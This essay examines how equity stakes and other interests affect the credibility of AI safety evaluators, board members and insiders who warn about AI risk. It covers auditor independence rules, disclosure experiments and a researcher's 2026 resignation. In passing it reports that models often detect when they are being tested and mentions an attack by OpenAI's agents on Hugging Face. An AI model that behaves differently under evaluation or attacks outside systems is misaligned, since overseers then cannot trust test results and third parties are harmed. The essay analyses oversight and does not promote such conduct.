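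A waiver makes it easier to recruit people who know an industry well. But the person who grants it usually wanted to make the appointment, and so has a reason to judge the conflict minor. A company that decided which of its own evaluators could keep their shares would have the same problem.

Auditors have no comparable allowance for small holdings. Under the SEC's rules, an accounting firm is not independent if anyone on the audit team, or a member of their immediate family, owns even one share in the client. The ban also covers the team's superiors and partners in the lead auditor's office. But it works only if it is enforced. In 2000, an independent review at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules, and almost half of the firm's partners admitted to at least one.

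AI developers could not copy these rules in full, because nearly all their staff own equity and few people would be left to do the work. They could apply the rules to a small group. If Anthropic had 100 evaluators, paying each an extra $2 million a year in cash instead of equity would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi reports for the year to September 2026. The company would find it harder to stop these evaluators from envying colleagues whose shares had risen fifteenfold.

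### Why disclosure is a weaker substitute

An easier remedy is to let people keep their stakes and disclose them publicly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jars closely helped them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

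The jars contained about $18 on average. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50. Those who earned more when the guesser guessed high suggested about $20 if guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who did not know, and their advisers earned more.

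Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more partly because they expected guessers to discount their advice and partly because they felt guessers had been warned. The second explanation resembles moral licensing, for which the evidence is weak, but the first does not depend on moral licensing. An evaluator whose readers know she owns shares might similarly feel she must sound more confident to be believed.

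Readers of a safety report would also struggle to adjust for a disclosed financial interest. If a developer stated that the average author owned $3 million in equity, a regulator would not know whether to treat a 2% estimate of some risk as 3% or as 20%.

Those advisers had no way to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between an incentive that created a conflict and one that did not. Advisers who were required or allowed to disclose their choice turned down the conflict more often, and their clients got better advice. Apparently they wanted to be able to say they had nothing to disclose.

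The two results have different implications before and after Anthropic's lock-up ends. Until then, most staff cannot get rid of their shares, so disclosure might make their reports less reliable. Once they can sell, a developer could publish how many authors of each safety report own equity, without naming them. An author who wanted that number to be zero could help by selling her shares.

### Independence rules for outside evaluators

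Developers also use outsiders to test their models, but no American law appears to forbid those outsiders from owning shares in the companies whose models they test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how far they used third-party evaluators, but it does not require them to use any and sets no standard for the evaluators' independence. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, calls for independent external evaluations of the riskiest models. A developer can skip these evaluations if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

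Independence therefore depends largely on rules that evaluation organisations set for themselves. METR's policy of taking no payment from AI developers removes the most obvious pressure on it as an organisation, but such a policy does not by itself restrict what an evaluator's staff may own. Many people who evaluate models once worked at AI developers, and those who left with vested shares could still profit when a former employer's model passes a test. Evaluation organisations could adopt the auditors' ban and require new staff to sell such shares before they test anything.

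An evaluator that takes no money may still depend on a developer for access. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication, which METR said was not true of any other report on its website. METR had received confidential information in exchange, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check the text, but readers could not know whether the approval requirement also affected the conclusions.

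Evidence from another industry suggests that evaluators report more truthfully when the company they evaluate doesn't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

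The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much each contributed. The old auditors were biased because they wanted to be hired again, not because they owned shares in the factories. AI developers could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund that assigned evaluators to models, which would also stop a developer from replacing a harsh evaluator with a lenient one.

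In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but do their testing inside the company. According to thezvi, Anthropic will admit them without waiting for its rivals, but will slow development only if the industry does so together. The company's promise lacks the legal force of the rules for auditors. The promise's value depends on whether the evaluators can own Anthropic's shares, publish without its approval and keep their access after an unwelcome finding.

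Before an evaluator starts work, her terms should settle what happens to any shares she holds in the company, because insider-trading law could stop her from selling them for as long as she works inside it.

### What disinterested overseers can know

People without a stake usually know less about the company than people with one, and directors who are not told about a product cannot judge whether it is safe, however independent they are. Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her successors on the board disputed her wider account of Altman's dismissal.

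Companies outside AI show a similar pattern. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied American companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. The study measured financial performance, not safety, but an AI developer is surely among the companies that outsiders find hardest to understand.

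Overseers' decisions can also be biased by the people who inform them. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that unbiased staff would warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. If a board blocks every model that staff warn about, about 1.2% of the models it approves are dangerous. If equity makes staff slower to see danger, so that they warn about only 60% of the dangerous models, that share rises to about 4.7%. This is almost four times as high, even though the board has no stake and follows the evidence it receives.

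Removing the stakes of the people at the top is therefore not enough if everyone below them keeps theirs. In the example, giving the staff who run the tests cash instead of equity might do more good than replacing the directors. A board could also hire a few technical advisers whom managers could not dismiss, and let evaluators report their findings directly to it.

Outside evaluators also depend on what the company tells them. For a report on GPT-5, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it trained the model. METR could test the model itself, but had to take some of those answers on trust. An embedded evaluator could read the training records and talk to the engineers, so she would rely less on what the company chose to tell her. But she would work among people who own equity, and might come to share their confidence or hope for a job at the company. Short assignments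 would limit that risk, though each new evaluator would need months to learn what her predecessor knew. Barring evaluators from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards would also limit it, without the need to replace them so often.

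## What outsiders can infer from a reduced stake

Directors, regulators and the public depend on insiders to tell them what AI models can do, so they have to decide how far to believe each one. One of the best-known warnings of 2026 came from a researcher who had given up equity in one AI developer and kept his equity in another. People disagreed about how much either choice should affect his credibility.

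### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data.

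In a thread on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied this was a marketing stunt. According to the extract in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but admit their fears in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, and that people at Anthropic understood them well but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

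Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He said in Axios' *Scoop* that he left with no equity because none vested until staff had stayed for six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the race would make companies do later.

NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* treated the whistleblower's lost equity as a reason to take him seriously, because most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe. It is unclear how much he lost. If his grant vested evenly over four years, two more months of work would have brought him an eighth of it, or $500,000 of a hypothetical $4 million grant. To earn the other $3.5 million, he would have had to work another three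 and a half years at a company he considered irresponsible.

Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, and he has not disclosed how much.

### The argument at Stanford

On November 9 Coxon spoke at Stanford University with the political theorist Rob Reich (not Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary). Reich asked whether Coxon's OpenAI shares undermined his credibility, NDTV reported. Coxon called the shares "blood money" and agreed that giving them up might make his case easier to argue, but said he kept them because he liked money.

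Reich thought Coxon was passing up the moral high ground. If someone says a company may kill everyone but will get richer if that company does well, he seems not to take his own warning fully seriously. Listeners who notice this may stop paying attention before they hear the evidence.

Coxon answered that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. He also told Reich that Reich could stop asking the question, and agreed when Reich called this a dodge. The remark still has a serious point. Whether OpenAI is reckless doesn't depend on who owns its shares, and if an audience cares more about Coxon's finances than about his claims, that is the audience's choice.

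The shares also gave Coxon a reason to keep quiet. If governments took his advice and slowed AI development, OpenAI would probably lose value, and he would lose money. This could reassure a listener who only wants to know whether he is sincere. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he had attacked Anthropic alone, the shares would look worse, because trouble at Anthropic might help its rival OpenAI.

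A few days later, after ridicule on social media, Coxon promised to give the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Zvi's *AI #195* also listed the pledge among that week's news. Coxon did not name the recipients. He plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on AI safety research, so outsiders might suspect that he is funding his next job. He could rule this out by naming the recipients and excluding any future employer.

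### Sincerity and better judgment

Giving up money might improve a person's judgment, or it might only show that she already meant what she said. Coxon concluded that the AI race was reckless while he still expected to receive Anthropic equity, so losing it can't have produced that opinion, but it is evidence that he was sincere. An employee who refuses equity when she is hired, and tells nobody, may judge better for years without outsiders learning anything about her.

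The distinction affects which of a person's statements deserve more trust. If an evaluator's sale of her shares reveals that money never mattered much to her, outsiders can also place more trust in the reports she wrote before the sale. If the sale instead improves her judgment, only her later reports become more reliable, and perhaps not immediately, because bias can persist after the stake is gone.

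Economists use the term "costly signal" for an action that reveals something because it requires a sacrifice. Michael Spence, who developed the theory in 1973, used the example of education. An employer can learn something about a worker from her degree even if she learned nothing useful while earning it, provided that able people find degrees easier to earn.

Suppose that resigning early costs a researcher *c*, that a public warning brings him attention and job offers worth *b*, and that a sincere person values giving the warning at a further *s*. An insincere person resigns only if *b* is greater than *c*, and a sincere one resigns if *b* + *s* is. The resignation therefore distinguishes between them only when

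*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

If leaving cost Coxon $500,000, his resignation is good evidence of sincerity as long as he expected to gain much less than that from becoming known. People viewed his post more than 115 million times within days, but he told AFP that he was very surprised by everything that followed. That is only his word, but hardly any resignation letters reach such an audience, and he had no good reason to expect his would. By the time he pledged his OpenAI shares, he was famous and strangers were mocking him for keeping them. The pledge is weaker evidence of what he believes because refusing to make it had become so unpleasant.

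His OpenAI shares may also have made it easier to leave Anthropic. Someone with $5 million proves less by giving up another $500,000 than someone with $100,000 does, because the money would add a tenth to the first person's wealth but multiply the second's by six. Daniel Kokotajlo sent a stronger signal when he left OpenAI, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Even strong evidence that someone is sincere doesn't show that they are right. In 2011 a retired New York transit worker spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on May 21. Nobody could reasonably doubt that he believed it. Coxon has much better evidence, since a pretraining researcher can watch models improve before the public sees them. But his job gave him less insight into whether rival companies and governments could agree to slow down, which also affects the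 level of danger.

### Why people who resign are not typical insiders

Insiders who resign in protest were probably already among the most worried. A company with thousands of staff will usually have a few very worried people, whether or not the danger is great, so a single resignation is weaker evidence of great danger than it seems.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each employee has a 0.1% chance of publicly resigning in protest in a given year if the risk is high, and a 0.02% chance if it is low. Among 5,300 employees, about as many as Anthropic had in September 2026, the chance that at least one resigns that year is 99.5% if the risk is high and 65% if it is low. An outsider who initially put the chance of high risk at 50% should raise it only to 60% on learning that somebody had resigned.

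The number of resignations is more informative. Exactly five in a year would be about 45 times as likely if the risk were high, and would raise the estimated probability that it is high to about 98%. This assumes that people decide independently. After a post as famous as Coxon's, another researcher might resign because he had made it easier, or because she had seen how much attention he got. Later resignations should therefore count for less.

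The people who stay are not typical either, because the most worried candidates may never apply and the most worried employees may leave. But someone can stay and still be worried. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

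Surveys can reach people who would never resign or write a viral post. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, before the most recent advances. All of them had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many of these researchers worked at universities, so the fear isn't confined to people AI developers pay in equity. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, though.

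If industry researchers gave lower estimates of risk than university researchers, their equity would be only one possible reason. The two groups also know different things, have different colleagues and chose their employers partly because of what they already believed.

Anthropic cut its donation match from three-for-one to one-for-one in May 2024. Comparing people hired a few weeks apart, on either side of the change, would be a cleaner test because they should be much alike in other ways. If an anonymous survey found that those with the higher match considered Anthropic's models safer than the later hires did, the larger charitable stake would be a likely cause. The company was small then, so the survey could detect only a large difference.

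### How much to believe a reassurance or a warning

An evaluator who has to report on every model speaks to outsiders whether or not she is alarmed. They still have to decide how much her shares should affect their trust in her, which depends on what she reports.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model's risk is high. All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator without a stake reassures the public with probability 0.3 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. For an evaluator who owns shares, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. Either evaluator gives a warning whenever she doesn't give a reassurance. By Bayes' rule,

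new odds = old odds × P(statement if risk is high) / P(statement if risk is low).

When the evaluator without a stake gives a reassurance, the fraction is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so even odds become 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27%.

| What the evaluator says | Estimate if she has no stake | Estimate if she owns shares |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 27% | 40% |
| Warning | 78% | 80% |

A shareholder in an AI developer has a financial reason to say that its models are safe, so outsiders learn much less from her reassurances than they would if she held no equity. Her equity makes almost no difference to how much they learn from her warnings, because those go against her financial interest. American courts apply a similar idea in their hearsay rules. They may admit an absent witness's earlier statement if it was so contrary to her financial interest that a reasonable person would have made it only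 if she believed it.

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its reassurances has the most to gain from evaluators who hold no equity, while a critic has less to gain from divesting. On these figures, Coxon was roughly right that giving up his shares would change little, at least for listeners who already believed his warning went against his own interests.

The shareholder is still the worse evaluator overall. She publicly calls 60% of the dangerous models safe, compared with 30% for her colleague. If half the models are dangerous, she misjudges 35% of all models and her colleague misjudges 25%.

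A shareholder's warning can be stronger or weaker evidence than her colleague's. In the table it is slightly stronger, because her shares cut the probability that she raises a false alarm from 0.2 to 0.1. If they cut it only to 0.15, her warning would raise the outsider's estimate to 73%, less than her colleague's would.

An evaluator who sells her shares moves from the right-hand column to the left only if she then starts to judge as her colleague does. If half the bias remains, she reassures with probability 0.45 when the risk is high and 0.85 when it is low. Her reassurance then lowers the estimate to 35%, which is between the values in the two columns.

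A statement also counts as being against the speaker's interest only if she could lose something by making it. Andrew Ho, a former researcher, told Fortune that his $700,000 of OpenAI equity was overvalued. Even if the interview had lowered the company's value by 0.1%, he would have lost only $700. That is too little to prove he was sincere, although he may well have been.

### If talk of danger raises valuations

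The example assumes that a warning lowers the share price, but some critics believe it raises the price. The Los Angeles Times column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) accuses AI companies of boasting that their models can find unknown security flaws and then selling services to find and patch them. On this view, a frightening statement helps advertise the company's services. A developer could also gain from fear if it led to strict rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

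If the critics are right, a shareholder will warn too readily. Suppose she warns with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.5 when it is low. Her warning raises the outsider's estimate only to 62%, and her reassurance, which now runs against her interest, lowers it to 29%.

| Evaluator | Estimate after a reassurance | Estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 27% | 78% |
| Shareholder, if warnings lower the price | 40% | 80% |
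| Shareholder, if warnings raise the price | 29% | 62% |
| Shareholder, if the outsider thinks either is equally likely | 36% | 67% |

The last row probably describes most of the public, who can't easily tell what is good for an AI company's share price. For them, an evaluator without shares is more informative whatever she says. Colleagues can better judge which decisions would be expensive. An employee who holds shares and asks them to delay a release can point out that she would lose money too, which may make her more persuasive than someone with nothing at stake.

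The events of autumn 2026 are some evidence against the critics. Days after Coxon's post, Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to list that year, citing concerns about AI safety as the main reason. Globes reported that the listing could have raised at least $60 billion. A company that profited from fear should have wanted to list while fear was high. But Globes left open whether Coxon had caused the delay or prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, so public fear did not stop investors from buying.

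The critics' theory also fits some warnings much better than others. Claiming that a model can find security flaws in minutes makes it look powerful to customers, but admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its models gives them a reason to stay away. A warning is also easier to dismiss as marketing if the speaker asks nothing of the company. Coxon, by contrast, told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to build AI that improves itself, which would mean giving up the kind of progress investors are paying for.

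### The interests that remain

A person who has given up all her equity may still depend on her salary. If an engineer earns $400,000 at an AI developer and could earn $200,000 elsewhere, dismissal would cost her $1 million over five years. Unlike shares, her salary doesn't fall by 10% when the company's value does, so it gives her more reason to avoid annoying her managers than to want a high valuation.

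*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes several pressures the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expected before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. They included relying on a high salary, owning equity, and working among people who might influence his views. He planned to live cheaply enough that he could afford to leave or lose the value of his equity. He also noted that he already owned shares in listed companies tied to AI, so refusing Anthropic's equity would not have ended his financial interest in the industry.

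An employee's friends and colleagues may well influence her more than her shares do. If everyone she eats lunch with believes the company is the world's best hope, she risks friendships as well as money by disagreeing. If she never thinks about her equity when she argues for a costly precaution, she can fairly cite that as a reason to worry about other pressures first. But her not thinking about it is weak evidence that the equity has no effect, because the bias that matters most is the kind she wouldn't notice.

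Selling equity doesn't remove a conflict of interest that comes from a personal relationship. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* why the couple had no immediate plan to give up all her equity. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought divesting would make little difference to his conflict of interest, since he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran.

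Status and ideology can also bias people in the company's favour. Altman refused equity but still said power came closer to explaining why he did his job. If Coxon describes Anthropic's staff correctly, they believe they must build dangerous AI because others would do it less responsibly. Someone who believes this has a reason to keep building, and to think the models are safe enough to continue, even if she owns no equity.

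Critics have interests of their own. A researcher who becomes famous for warning about AI may lose her audience, speaking invitations and perhaps her next job if she decides the danger is smaller than she thought. Her pay may also depend on AI companies' success. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan reports that the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies going public.

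Coxon has sometimes spoken against his interest as a critic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to competition, and that the staff's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive. At Stanford he said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to an AI company. He would have had little reason to say any of this if he wanted only to keep his new audience. But if he might go back, he also has a reason not to offend a future employer.

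### When arguments are enough

One objection to considering a speaker's financial stake is that people should judge arguments on their merits. A sound argument from a greedy person is still sound, and looking into a speaker's finances can become an excuse for not answering the argument. If Coxon says that companies under pressure to race will skip steps in oversight, anyone can examine his reasoning and compare it with what has happened in other industries, and his shares have no bearing on whether he is right.

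Carlsmith's former team at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, tried to make this kind of scrutiny possible. It wanted to explain its views on AI fully enough that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust its staff could be persuaded or show them where they had gone wrong. The team recognised that most of its audience would never read so closely, but hoped that others could at least check parts of the work.

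Outsiders have to rely on testimony when they can't examine the evidence. An evaluator may have read confidential records, or combined dozens of weak clues into a judgment she can't fully explain. She also chooses which tests to describe, and a report containing only true statements can mislead if she leaves out tests with alarming results. A regulator with two weeks to read the report can't repeat her work. In these cases it is reasonable to ask what the evaluator would lose by giving the opposite answer.

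Coxon said that executives express fears in private that they soften for the press. Only people who were present can confirm this, so his honesty matters a great deal. He also told Axios that models often detect when people are testing them, which outside evaluators can check if a company gives them access. His prediction that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027 depends on his judgment, and giving up shares doesn't show that his judgment is good.

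A track record would help more with predictions like that one. Carlsmith had published many of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so readers can compare them with what he writes now. A change might mean he has learned something, and he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. But readers can ask him what evidence changed his mind and judge whether it should have.

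Testimony also deserves more weight when the company could easily disprove it. For example, if Hubinger was wrong to say that Anthropic had no plan, the company could publish its plan.
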